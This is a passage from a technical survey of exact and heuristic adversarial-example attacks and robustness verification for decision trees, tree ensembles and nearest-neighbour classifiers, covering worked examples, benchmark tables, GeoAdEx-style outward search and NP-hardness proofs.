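For a single decision tree, the inner minimisation can be solved from the list of gaps alone, without a solver. Chen and colleagues compute the box of every leaf in one pass down the tree, measure the distance from x to each leaf with a different label, and keep the smallest distance. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

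Consider this tree and the input x = (4, 4):

- The root tests x1 ≤ 5.
- If the answer is yes, the next test is x2 ≤ 9, which leads to leaf A (yes) or leaf B (no).
- If the answer at the root is no, the next test is x1 ≤ 8. A no leads to leaf E. A yes leads to a final test, x2 ≤ 3, and then to leaf C (yes) or leaf D (no).

| Leaf | x1 | x2 | Label | Gaps | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
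| A | up to 5 | up to 9 | − | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | up to 5 | above 9 | + | 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | (5, 8] | up to 3 | + | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| D | (5, 8] | above 3 | − | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | above 8 | any | + | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The input is in leaf A. C is the nearest leaf labelled + in all three norms, and (5.001, 3) is an adversarial example just inside C. D is closer than C in ℓ1 and ℓ2, but it has the same label as A.

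Chen and colleagues also give a faster version for ℓ∞ that takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone. As it moves down the tree, it keeps track of the largest gap so far instead of computing all the gaps at each leaf. In the example, the largest gap is 0 at the root. It becomes 5 on the way into B, so the best distance is 5 at first. On the right side of the root, the largest gap is 1. It stays at 1 on the way to C, which lowers the best distance to 1, and rises to 4 on the way to E. The printed pseudocode starts the best distance at 0, which must be a slip, since no later value could then replace it, and it should start at infinity.

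Each test can only shrink a box, so the gaps never get smaller further down the tree. An implementation can therefore skip any subtree whose largest gap is already at least the best distance found so far, much as screening skips quadratic programs. In the example, it would skip E.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) compute the same minimum over leaves to find counterfactual explanations, which are changes that would have altered a decision, such as the extra income that would have secured a loan. They note that finding the smallest such change is formally the same problem as finding an adversarial example. Within a leaf, they set each feature to the median of its current value and the two ends of its interval. For leaf C, the median of 4, 5 and 8 is 5, and the median of 4, −∞ and 3 is 3, giving the point (5, 3).

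They also handle trees that test weighted combinations of features, which need a solver for each leaf but usually have far fewer leaves than ordinary trees.

### Close in the tree, far away in the input space

Papernot and colleagues designed what they believed was the first attack on decision trees, and it does not measure these distances. They start at the leaf that contains x, go up to its parent, and look for a leaf with a different label under the parent's other branch. If they find none, they go up another level. Once they find one, they change the features tested on the path to that leaf so that x ends up there.

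In the example, this attack starts at A, goes up to the test x2 ≤ 9 and finds B on the other side. It raises x2 from 4 to just above 9, a change of 5. The exact attack reaches C with an ℓ∞ change of only 1, but C is on the other side of the root. C is five steps from A along the branches of the tree, while B is two steps away.

Distance in the tree depends on the order of the tests, while distance in the input space depends on how far x is from their thresholds. Training puts a test near the root because it separates the classes well there, but x may still be close to its threshold. Two leaves with the same parent differ in only one test, so an attacker can move x from one to the other by changing one feature, but the change may have to be large.

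The heuristic is therefore better at changing few features than at keeping each change small. Papernot and colleagues say that it does not explicitly minimise the change but in practice alters a tiny proportion of the features. On MNIST, its changes had an average ℓ1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks they used on neural networks and two other kinds of model. ℓ∞ measures only the largest change to any feature, regardless of how many features change, so it puts this heuristic at a disadvantage.

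### Results on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues compared the attacks on nine two-class datasets, which had 2 to 54 features and 483 to 13,007 training points. Four of the nine had at most ten features. They first reduced the pixels in the three image datasets to 25 features by principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with fewer weighted combinations of them. They limited the trees to a depth of five, so no tree had more than 32 leaves. For each classifier, they attacked 100 test points that it labelled correctly and averaged the ℓ∞ size of the changes.

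In the table, "direct" is the straight-line attack and "heuristic" is the tree attack of Papernot and colleagues. The black-box attack is decision-based.

| Dataset | 1-NN: direct | 1-NN: black-box | 1-NN: exact | Tree: heuristic | Tree: black-box | Tree: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | .442 | .336 | .151 | .140 | .139 | .070 |
| Cancer | .223 | .364 | .137 | .459 | .334 | .255 |
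| Covtype | .130 | .199 | .066 | .254 | .083 | .051 |
| Diabetes | .074 | .112 | .035 | .237 | .133 | .085 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | .080 | .140 | .029 | .189 | .134 | .079 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | .187 | .244 | .075 | .262 | .185 | .115 |
| Fourclass | .109 | .124 | .090 | .288 | .197 | .137 |
| Halfmoon | .070 | .129 | .058 | .098 | .148 | .085 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | .161 | .251 | .070 | .219 | .171 | .123 |

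On the Australian data, the heuristic and the black-box attack both needed changes about twice as large as the exact attack on the tree did. On Covtype, the heuristic needed changes five times as large, and the black-box attack needed changes 1.6 times as large. The black-box attack beat the heuristic on every dataset except Halfmoon, even though it had no access to the tree's structure.

For 1-NN, the straight-line attack came closest to the exact attack on Fourclass and Halfmoon, which have only two features each. Its changes were about 1.2 times as large as the exact attack's on those two datasets and between 1.6 and 2.9 times as large on the others.

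A weak attack can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. On Covtype, the direct attack on 1-NN gives an average of .130 and the heuristic attack on the tree gives .254, so the tree appears about twice as robust. The exact attacks give .066 for 1-NN and .051 for the tree. This difference is small, and the 100 test points may differ between the classifiers, but the tree's apparent advantage came from the weaker attacks. The tree has the larger exact average on seven of the other eight datasets.

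Yang and colleagues left Kantchelian and colleagues' earlier exact attack out of the table because it achieves the same results on single trees. That attack uses a mixed-integer program, which isn't necessary for a single tree.

### How far the method carries over

The region-based attack carries over completely from 1-NN to a single tree. Both classifiers have few enough cells to check one by one, and the distance to a tree's box-shaped cell is easier to compute than the distance to a Voronoi cell.

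Later work on single trees still uses this method. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) builds on it, for any ℓp norm, to handle a special kind of forest. It computes the boxes once and reuses them for every input. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (2023) applies the algorithm of Chen and colleagues unchanged to trees that classify driving situations. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still describes exact verification as generally possible for decision trees, in contrast to state-of-the-art neural networks. It adds that the training method affects how long verification takes, and that this should be considered when choosing one.

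More recent theory explains why the complete search works so well for nearest neighbours when k = 1 and becomes harder for larger k. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) treats the same problem as a search for counterfactual explanations. For ℓ2 distances, it gives an algorithm that runs in time n^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k. It also proves that no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of n unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

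The choice of distance matters too. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete when ℓ1 replaces ℓ2 both for choosing neighbours and for measuring the change. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. The problem is also NP-complete when all features are yes-or-no and distance is the number of features that differ. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones are manageable. For k = 1, general-purpose solvers found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. In one example with black-and-white MNIST images, the smallest change that turned a 4 into a 9 flipped 13 of the 784 pixels.

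## Searching outward from the input

An attack that checks every cell spends most of its time on cells far from the input x. A 3-NN rule with 1,000 stored points has up to 166 million cells, but the nearest adversarial one may be only two or three cells from x. GeoAdEx, the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, starts in the cell containing x and searches outward in order of distance, so it can stop at the first cell with a different label.

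### How GeoAdEx works

A facet is the flat piece of boundary that two neighbouring cells share. GeoAdEx keeps facets in a priority queue, a list from which it always removes the item closest to x. The search has four steps:

1. Find the cell that contains x and add its facets to the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If the cell beyond it has a different label, stop. The distance to this facet is the robustness radius.
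4. If the search has already visited the cell beyond it, ignore the facet. Otherwise enter that cell and add its facets to the queue. Go back to step 2.

The 1-NN rule from the previous section stores (4, 0) and (−2, 2) with the label − and (4, 2) with the label +. The input (0, 0) lies in the cell of (−2, 2). That cell shares one facet with the cell of (4, 0), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.63 from the input, and another with the + cell of (4, 2), at a distance of 1.41. The halfway line between (−2, 2) and (4, 2) is x1 = 1, which is only 1 away from the input, but the part of the line below x2 = 1 lies inside the cell of (4, 0) and is not a facet. The search first removes the facet at 0.63 from the queue and enters the cell of (4, 0), whose label is −. This cell also shares a facet with the + cell, again at 1.41. Both facets left in the queue lead to the + cell, so the search stops at the next one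 with a radius of 1.41.

Finding a cell's neighbours is most of the work. For larger k, each cell belongs to a set of k stored points, and a neighbouring cell's set differs in exactly one of them. There are k(n − k) possible swaps, or 2,991 for k = 3 and n = 1,000, and each gives a halfway boundary that may touch the cell. For each swap, GeoAdEx solves a quadratic program for the point closest to x that lies both in the cell and on the halfway boundary. It adds that point's distance from x to the queue, unless no such point exists, in which case the boundary is not a facet of the cell. GeoAdEx uses the fast dual solver that Wang and colleagues designed for 1-NN, which detects that there is no such point when the dual objective grows without limit.

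Sitawarin and colleagues prove that a stored point can enter the set only if its ordinary Voronoi cell touches that of at least one of the k current points. If each ordinary cell touches at most ℓ others, this leaves at most k²ℓ swaps to test. This helps when there are few features, but in high dimensions an ordinary cell can have a very large number of neighbours.

GeoAdEx also skips any facet further than the best adversarial example found so far. The distance to the whole halfway boundary is often enough to rule a facet out, as in the screening by Wang and colleagues. GeoAdEx first runs the gradient-based attack of Sitawarin and Wagner to get an initial limit. Running this attack first cut the total running time on the Covtype data from 1,163 to 561 seconds.

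### Why the first adversarial cell is the nearest

The proof comes from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), which presented the same kind of search for neural networks. Let p be an adversarial point as close to x as any other, and consider the straight line from x to p. Distance from x grows along this line, so every point before p is closer to x than p is and therefore has the same label as x. The line passes through harmless cells until it enters an adversarial cell at p.

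The search begins in the first cell on the line, and until it stops, at least one cell on the line is unvisited. The search has visited the cell just before the first unvisited one, so the facet between the two is still in the queue. The line crosses that facet at a distance of at most r, so the facet itself is no further than r. Because GeoAdEx always removes the nearest facet, it never removes one beyond r before it stops. The number of cells is finite, so the search does stop, and because no adversarial cell is closer than r, it stops at exactly r.

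The line may pass through a corner where several cells meet, instead of crossing one facet at a time. Shifting the line slightly avoids the corner, and the argument then holds with a distance as close to r as we like.

A similar argument shows that the distances of the removed facets never decrease. When the search enters a cell and adds a new facet, the straight line from x to the nearest point of that facet has to leave the previously visited region through a facet that was in the queue before this step. That earlier facet cannot be further from x than the new one. The distance of each removed facet is therefore a lower bound on the radius. In the example, removing the facet at 0.63 proves that no adversarial example is closer than 0.63. If the exact version runs out of time, the distance of the last removed facet is a certified lower bound, and the closest adversarial example found so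 far gives an upper bound.

### Results, and the price of speed

For k = 1, the exact version works, but it was slower than the sorting and screening method of Wang and colleagues on all seven datasets tested. It took between 15 and 19,307 seconds, while their method took between 2 and 333 seconds.

For larger k, Sitawarin and colleagues scaled the method up with an approximation. GeoAdEx considers only the m stored points closest to each of the k current points, instead of finding the true neighbours of each ordinary Voronoi cell. The main experiments used m = 20 and a limit of 100 seconds per input. This version can miss a facet that leads to the nearest adversarial cell, so its answer may not be optimal, and the last removed distance is no longer a valid lower bound. Leaving out constraints also makes cells look larger than they are, so the search may treat a false boundary as a facet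 or underestimate the distance to a real one. GeoAdEx corrects this for adversarial facets by using the full set of constraints, so the adversarial examples it returns are genuine.

The table gives the mean ℓ2 change for k = 3 over 100 test inputs and the total running time. The earlier attack is Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient-based attack, which was the strongest competitor on all seven datasets.

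| Dataset | Earlier attack | GeoAdEx | Ratio | Time, earlier attack | Time, GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | .4242 | .3646 | 0.86 | 654 s | 3,351 s |
| Covtype | .1931 | .1448 | 0.75 | 1,225 s | 727 s |
| Diabetes | .1055 | .0786 | 0.75 | 465 s | 1,987 s |
| Fourclass | .1079 | .1073 | 0.99 | 336 s | 1,424 s |
| Gaussian | .0442 | .0426 | 0.96 | 811 s | 2,525 s |
| Letters | .1128 | .1091 | 0.97 | 3,372 s | 4,030 s |
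| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | .1554 | .1509 | 0.97 | 972 s | 6,427 s |

Averaged over the datasets, GeoAdEx's changes were 11% smaller than the best competitor's for k = 3, 8% smaller for k = 5 and 4% smaller for k = 7. The largest difference on a single dataset was 25%. For k = 7, the gradient-based attack was better on three datasets, by about 2% at most. Sitawarin and colleagues say GeoAdEx can take ten times as long as the second-best attack. Their paper lists identical running times for all three values of k, probably by mistake, so the times allow only a rough comparison.

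Extra time helps GeoAdEx more than the other attacks. With about one second per input, at least one competitor was both faster and more effective on the Australian and Diabetes datasets. With longer limits, GeoAdEx's changes were smaller than the second-best attack's by 10% on Australian, 15% on Covtype and 20% on Diabetes, while the other attacks improved little or not at all.

With a small m, the search can miss nearby adversarial cells and keep expanding, while a large m makes each cell take longer to process. On Diabetes, 41 of 100 searches ran out of time with m = 5, compared with 10 with m = 60 and 17 with m = 120.

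GeoAdEx has the greatest advantage when the classes overlap, so that small cells with different labels lie close together. The paper reports changes up to five times smaller than the baselines' in such cases, but the gap depends on the baseline. On two overlapping Gaussian clouds with k = 7, GeoAdEx needed an average change of .0425, compared with .2204 for the approximate attack of Yang and colleagues and .0463 for the gradient-based attack. GeoAdEx therefore improved on the gradient-based attack by only 8%.

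### The same search on a forest

The construction below extends the search to forests. Both the construction and the account of its weaknesses are original reasoning rather than published work, and no experiment has tested the construction.

The thresholds divide the input space into a grid of boxes, which serve as the cells. All points in a box reach the same leaf in each tree, so they have the same label. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses this fact to encode the search for a nearest counterfactual as a set of constraints. It replaces each feature's exact value with the interval between two consecutive thresholds. This loses nothing, because all values in an interval give the same result at every split.

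If we number the intervals of each feature from left to right, we can write each grid box as a list of d whole numbers. A neighbouring box differs by one in a single number, so moving to it means crossing one threshold. A box has at most 2d neighbours, and we can list them without any geometric computation. With 25 features, that is at most 50 neighbours, compared with 2,991 possible swaps for the 3-NN rule above.

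The search does not need a solver to test whether a boundary is real, because every grid box contains points and every side shared by two boxes is a genuine facet. The distance from x to a box is the norm of the vector of gaps between them in each coordinate, and computing it takes O(d) time. To find the label of a new box, the attacker runs the forest on any point inside it.

The queue can hold boxes instead of facets, because when the search steps away from x, the new box is exactly as far from x as the facet it crosses. The search can reach every box by only moving outward, because a straight line from x to any box never reverses direction in any feature.

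The proof for GeoAdEx applies almost unchanged. The line from x to the closest adversarial point, at distance r, crosses one threshold after another, and every box it passes through is at most r from x. Until the search stops, the next unvisited box on the line is in the queue, so the search never visits a box farther than r from x. This works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because the distance from x grows steadily along the line in each norm. The lower bound also holds.

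Forests have an advantage over nearest-neighbour classifiers in this search. GeoAdEx lost its guarantees because listing all the neighbours of an order-k cell took too long. On a forest's grid, the complete list is quick to compute, so the attacker never has to approximate it, and an interrupted search still gives a valid certificate.

In the running example, T1 votes + if x1 > 5, T2 votes + if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes + if x2 > 6. The search from (4, 4) in ℓ2 goes as follows.

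| Step | x1 | x2 | Votes of T1, T2, T3 | Forest | Distance | Boxes added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 5] | up to 6 | −, −, − | − | 0 | right (1), left (1), top (2) |
| 1 | above 5 | up to 6 | +, −, − | − | 1 | top right (2.24) |
| 2 | up to 3 | up to 6 | −, +, − | − | 1 | top left (2.24) |
| 3 | (3, 5] | above 6 | −, −, + | − | 2 | none |
| 4 | above 5 | above 6 | +, −, + | + | 2.24 | search stops |

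The search returns √5 ≈ 2.24, the radius found by hand. If the attacker checks the label of each box when adding it to the queue, step 1 already gives an adversarial example at distance 2.24. From step 3 on, the attacker knows that the radius lies between 2 and 2.24. The search never reaches the two empty leaf tuples, in which T1 and T2 both vote +, because no threshold crossing leads to a region without points.

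The attacker could save steps by merging grid boxes that reach the same leaves, but one side of a box may then border several others. For example, if a tree tests x1 ≤ 5 and then tests x2 ≤ 6 only on the left branch, the right leaf's box meets both left boxes along a single side. This breaks a condition in the theorem of Jordan and colleagues, which requires any two cells that touch to meet in a complete face of both. The boxes of the full grid always satisfy this condition. The straight-line argument still holds for merged boxes if the search adds every neighbour across each side, but finding those neighbours takes more bookkeeping.

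### Too many harmless boxes

The search has to visit every box closer than the radius before it can stop, and their number can be enormous. Suppose an input has 25 features, each with one threshold at a distance of 0.1 and no other threshold nearby. Crossing m of these thresholds gives a box at a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.1 × √m in ℓ2 and 0.1 × m in ℓ1. The number of boxes within 0.3 of x therefore depends heavily on the norm:

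| Norm | Thresholds that may be crossed | Boxes within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | up to 3 | 2,626 |
| ℓ2 | up to 9 | 3,850,756 |
| ℓ∞ | all 25 | 33,554,432 |

If each feature had a second threshold within 0.3, the ℓ∞ count would rise to 3^25, or about 850 billion. A better search order cannot remove this difficulty in general, because computing the radius of a forest is NP-hard.

Jordan and colleagues reduce the same problem for neural networks by computing a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Where the network's confidence in the current label is high, the decision boundary must be some distance away, so the search can postpone those regions. A forest has no such limit because its output jumps at its thresholds. An attacker would instead need a lower bound on how far x must move to change enough votes.

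Ties are a particular problem in ℓ∞. In the example with 25 features, all 33,554,431 boxes other than the starting one are exactly 0.1 away. If only one of them is adversarial, the radius is 0.1, but the search may have to check millions of other boxes before finding it. In the three-tree forest, the queue after step 2 holds three boxes at an ℓ∞ distance of 2, one harmless and two adversarial, and the number of steps left depends on which comes out first. Ties are less common in GeoAdEx's own setting, because the attack measures ℓ2 distances to slanted boundaries.

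It would make sense to break ties in favour of boxes with more votes for another label. For ℓ∞, a binary search over possible radii can replace visiting boxes one by one. The distance to a box is the largest gap between x and the box along any feature, so the radius always equals the distance from x to a single threshold. A forest with 3,100 thresholds therefore has at most 3,100 possible radii, and the search needs about 12 yes-or-no tests of the kind that Chen and colleagues describe. Each test can still be hard, but it need not list every box.

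Shared thresholds cause no errors on the grid, because crossing one is a single step no matter how many trees change leaves. They would cause errors in a search that changed one leaf at a time, as GeoAdEx changes one stored point at a time. If T1 and T2 shared a threshold, changing only T1's leaf would give an empty tuple. Sitawarin and colleagues can avoid similar coincidences by adding a little random noise to the stored points, but moving a trained forest's thresholds would change the classifier under attack.

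Thresholds that nearly coincide slow the search further. If 50 trees test x1 at slightly different values between 4.9 and 5.1, the grid has dozens of thin boxes there, and the search must cross them one at a time, possibly again for every combination of the other features. Merging boxes would help only where neighbouring boxes reach the same leaves or where a bound proves that a whole group is harmless. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest a similar improvement for k-NN search, treating several harmless cells as one large cell.

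### Published methods that come close

GeoAdEx moves from cell to neighbouring cell in order of distance from the input. No published method appears to run it directly on a forest, though several combine some of its parts with other ideas.

The search by Jordan and colleagues, GeoCert, has the same queue and stopping rule but works on neural networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the input space into polyhedra and is linear within each one. The label can therefore change in the middle of a polyhedron, whereas a forest's label can change only at a threshold. Finding the distance to a facet also requires a linear or quadratic program, as in k-NN. On a network with 70 hidden units that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, GeoCert found an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.191 in 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.95 seconds for a mixed-integer program.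 On a different network, with 60 hidden units, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert's lower bounds were higher in every case tested.

*Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models* (Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2017) searches the threshold grid of a tree ensemble, starting from the input's own box. Its aim is to recommend actions, such as offering a discount to a customer whom a model expects to leave. An action moves one or more features to other intervals, at a cost set by experts in the field. The search looks for the sequence of actions with the greatest net profit, which is a reward for raising the probability of the desired class minus the cost of the actions. Its steps are much like those of an outward search on a forest, but their order is different. Two inputs in the same box get the same plan, even if one is much closer to a threshold, so the result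 is not a robustness radius. If there were no reward and each cost were the distance the input has to move, the problem would become finding the ℓ1 radius. It would not give the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius, because costs add up from one action to the next and those distances do not.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, which is also a best-first search but orders its candidates by the ensemble's output. It starts with an empty leaf tuple and adds one leaf per tree, always choosing a leaf that overlaps all the earlier ones. It scores each partial tuple by adding the values of the chosen leaves to the highest values the remaining trees could still contribute, then extends the tuple with the highest score. The search considers only leaves within ℓ∞ distance δ of the input, and a binary search over δ brackets the radius.

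On the running example with δ = 1.5, T3 can only vote −, while T1 and T2 can each vote either way. If votes count as +1 and −1, the highest possible total is initially 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so an adversarial example seems possible. Veritas then chooses a leaf for T1. If T1 votes +, x1 is above 5 and T2 must vote −, which makes the total −1. If T1 votes −, the total is at most −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Both totals are negative, so no adversarial example lies within 1.5. With δ = 2.5, T3 can also vote +, and the search completes the tuple +, −, + with a total of 1. The radius is therefore between 1.5 and 2.5, and testing further values of δ narrows the range.

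This order has an advantage over visiting cells by distance, because a single negative total can rule out every tuple that begins with the same leaves, however many boxes they cover. Veritas may therefore avoid most of the harmless cells near x, but it has to run a separate search for each δ. If a search stops early, the highest total still in its list is an upper bound on the output, so Veritas can also be used as a certifier.

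Blanchart (2021), in *An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability*, finds the exact closest point of another class in ℓ2 for random forests and boosted trees. The method builds boxes one feature at a time and discards a partial box as soon as its distance exceeds the current search range. A partial box stands for many complete ones, so discarding it avoids listing them all. The method also completes some boxes early by following them quickly through all the features, and whenever this produces a box of the desired class, the search range shrinks to the distance of that box. This is branch and bound, a search that drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. The range shrinks until nothing closer remains, whereas GeoAdEx's range grows until it reaches an adversarial cell.

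*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) is the closest method to GeoAdEx in its use of distance. It first converts the whole forest into an equivalent set of non-overlapping labelled boxes. It then arranges the boxes of each class in a KD-tree, a hierarchy in which every node stores a box that encloses all the boxes below it. Given an input, the search keeps the nodes in a priority queue and always opens the one whose enclosing box is nearest. It stops when that enclosing box is at least as far away as the best box found so far. Like GeoAdEx, it searches in order of distance, but it moves down a hierarchy instead of from neighbour to neighbour. It also never visits a harmless box, because the KD-tree it searches contains only boxes of the target class.

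The choice of norm therefore has a different effect. Khouna and colleagues measured slightly faster searches in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2 or ℓ1, because the distances to the enclosing boxes tend to be tighter bounds in ℓ∞. An outward search on the grid would instead have to visit more harmless boxes in ℓ∞ than in the other two norms.

The conversion takes most of the time, but it is done only once per forest. For a medical dataset and forests of 100 trees of depth 5, the conversion took 557 seconds, and 1,000 searches then took 45 seconds in total. An exact method based on mixed-integer programming took 1,143 seconds for the same 1,000 inputs. For 1,000 trees of depth 10, the conversion took 6,633 seconds, though an average search still took about 34 milliseconds. An attacker with only a few inputs may therefore prefer a method that starts from scratch for each one.

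Khouna and colleagues also tested a version that stops the conversion after a million boxes and stores the unresolved parts of the input space in a separate KD-tree. The nearest box of the target class gives an upper bound on the distance. If no unresolved part is closer, that box is the exact answer. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest unresolved part is a lower bound. This version cut preparation time for the forest of 1,000 trees from 6,633 to 180 seconds, and every answer was provably optimal in all the configurations they tested.

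## Why forests are hard to attack exactly

The exact methods described so far can all take exponential time on a forest with many trees and features. This is probably unavoidable, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an adversarial example at any distance is NP-complete for a general tree ensemble. Finding the nearest one is at least as hard. A polynomial-time attack that worked on every ensemble would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

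### A logic formula written as trees

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or" and may put "not" in front of any of them. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Take a formula with the variables a, b and c:

- Clause 1: a or b or c
- Clause 2: (not a) or b or (not c)
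- Clause 3: (not a) or (not b) or c

Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another. Only one combination of values makes a clause false. The leaf for that combination has the value −3, because there are three clauses, and all the other leaves have the value 1. The second tree, for example, outputs −3 only if a is true, b is false and c is true. The ensemble adds the three outputs and predicts + if the total is above zero.

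| a | b | c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | − |
| true | false | true | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | − |
| true | true | false | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | − |
| true | true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | + |

The other four combinations also make every clause true and give a total of 3. With m clauses, the tree for a false clause contributes −m and the other trees add at most m − 1, so one false clause makes the total negative. The ensemble therefore predicts + exactly when the whole formula is true.

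Suppose an attacker starts from the input where all the variables are false, which has the label −. Any adversarial example is a solution to the formula, and if none exists, the formula has no solution. A formula with three variables has only eight combinations of values to check, but one with 100 variables has about 10^30. The problem is in NP, because running the ensemble on a proposed example quickly confirms its label.

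The proof does not involve distance, so it applies to every norm. It also works for forests that vote, with a small change. Let each clause's tree vote + if the clause is true and − if it is false, and add two trees that always vote −. With three clauses, + then gets the required three votes out of five only if all three clauses are true.

Finding the nearest adversarial example is hard even when the attacker already knows another one. In practice they usually do, such as a training example that the forest gives a different label. Suppose every tree in the construction first tests an extra feature and outputs 1 if it is above 1,000. Raising that feature above 1,000 always changes the prediction, but the attacker still has to solve the formula to find out whether a smaller change would work.

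### Few trees or few features

NP-completeness concerns the hardest ensembles, and some kinds are easy. A single tree takes linear time, and Zhang and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for boosted trees with one test each. For T trees with at most L leaves each and d features, the limit that Chen and colleagues put on the number of valid leaf tuples also limits the time for the exact problem. It is on the order of the smaller of

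L^T and (2TL)^d

The first expression is polynomial if the number of trees is fixed, and the second if the number of features is fixed. Three trees with 32 leaves each have only 32,768 leaf tuples, even with 784 features. For 100 such trees and two features, the second expression is only about 41 million.

The second expression comes from a graph with one node for each leaf and a link between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region. A leaf tuple is therefore valid exactly when its T nodes form a clique, a group in which every two nodes are linked. A graph built from boxes in d dimensions can have far fewer large cliques than a general graph.

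Chen and colleagues list the cliques by adding one tree at a time. In the running example, T1 votes + if x1 > 5, T2 votes + if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes + if x2 > 6. The leaves of T1 and T2 form four pairs, three of which overlap. Combining those three with the two leaves of T3 gives the six valid tuples. The method discards the impossible pair before adding T3, which in a larger forest would save all the work on tuples that contain it.

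For a typical forest, neither bound is small enough to be useful. With 100 trees, 32 leaves per tree and 25 features, the second expression is about 10^95.

### The same problem for nearest neighbours

For k-NN with ℓ2 distances, the number of neighbours affects the difficulty of an exact attack much as the number of trees does for a forest. The number of possible cells grows as n^k, where n is the number of stored points, and an exact attack takes polynomial time for any fixed k. Barceló and colleagues group the cells by label. With k = 3, an input gets the label + if two stored + points are both at least as close to it as every stored − point, except possibly one. Each choice of the two + points and the excepted − point defines a polyhedron, and a quadratic program finds the point in it nearest to the input being attacked. For general k there are at most n^(2k) polyhedra.

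If k can grow with the data, the problem becomes NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove this by turning the search for a clique of k nodes in a graph into an attack on a nearest-neighbour rule:

1. Each node becomes a stored + point at distance α from the input. Two points are α apart if their nodes have a link, and further apart otherwise.
2. One stored − point lies at the input and k − 1 others lie extremely close to it.
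3. The rule uses 2k − 1 neighbours, so the input must move until k of the + points are at least as close as one of the − points.

If k nodes form a clique, their points and the original input are all α apart. For k = 3, these four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the input must move about 0.61α to reach the centre, which is equally close to all four. In general, the distance is α√(k/(2(k + 1))). If any two of the nodes have no link, their points are further apart and the input has to move further. Computing the exact radius therefore determines whether the graph has a clique of size k.

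*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that finding the smallest change that alters an ensemble's prediction is W[1]-hard when the number of trees is the parameter. Unless FPT equals W[1], the exponent of the input size in the running time must therefore depend on the number of trees. Barceló and colleagues showed the same for the number of neighbours. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, an advantage that ensembles of linear models do not share.

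These results measure change in different ways. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), a survey, notes that almost all work on the complexity of counterfactuals assumes yes-or-no features. It lists ensembles and most single models as hard cases, with decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers as the exceptions.

Despite the similar theory, k-NN and forests also differ greatly in practice. People often use k-NN with three or five neighbours, but a forest commonly has a hundred trees or more. The 3-NN rule in the earlier example had at most 166 million cells, compared with about 10^150 leaf tuples for 100 trees with 32 leaves each. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which covers models from single trees to ensembles, advises caution in drawing practical conclusions from complexity results. However, it finds that the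 choice of model strongly affects whether explanations are feasible at scale.

With ℓ1 distances, nearest-neighbour classifiers can be harder to attack than forests. Barceló and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 problem is NP-complete even for a 1-NN rule with just two stored points. Their proof encodes a knapsack problem, which means choosing items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each feature represents an item. Moving the feature far enough uses up the item's weight and brings the input closer to the other stored point, relative to the current one, in proportion to the item's value, so the attacker has to choose which features to move. Forests avoid this difficulty because their cells are boxes under any norm.

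### The attack as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the exact radius of an ensemble by writing the problem as a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. The program's size is proportional to that of the ensemble, so it is quick to write down, but solving it can take exponential time.

There is one threshold variable for each distinct threshold in the ensemble. It is 1 if the altered input x′ is at or below the threshold and 0 if x′ is above it. The running example has thresholds at 3 and 5 on x1 and at 6 on x2, so it needs three variables, p3, p5 and q6. There is also one variable per leaf, which is 1 if x′ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Let a⁺ and a⁻ stand for the two leaves of T1, b⁺ and b⁻ for those of T2, and c⁺ and c⁻ for those of T3. The constraints are:

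- **Thresholds:** p3 ≤ p5, because a value that is at most 3 is also at most 5.
- **One leaf per tree:** a⁺ + a⁻ = 1, b⁺ + b⁻ = 1 and c⁺ + c⁻ = 1.
- **Leaves match thresholds:** a⁻ = p5, b⁺ = p3 and c⁻ = q6.
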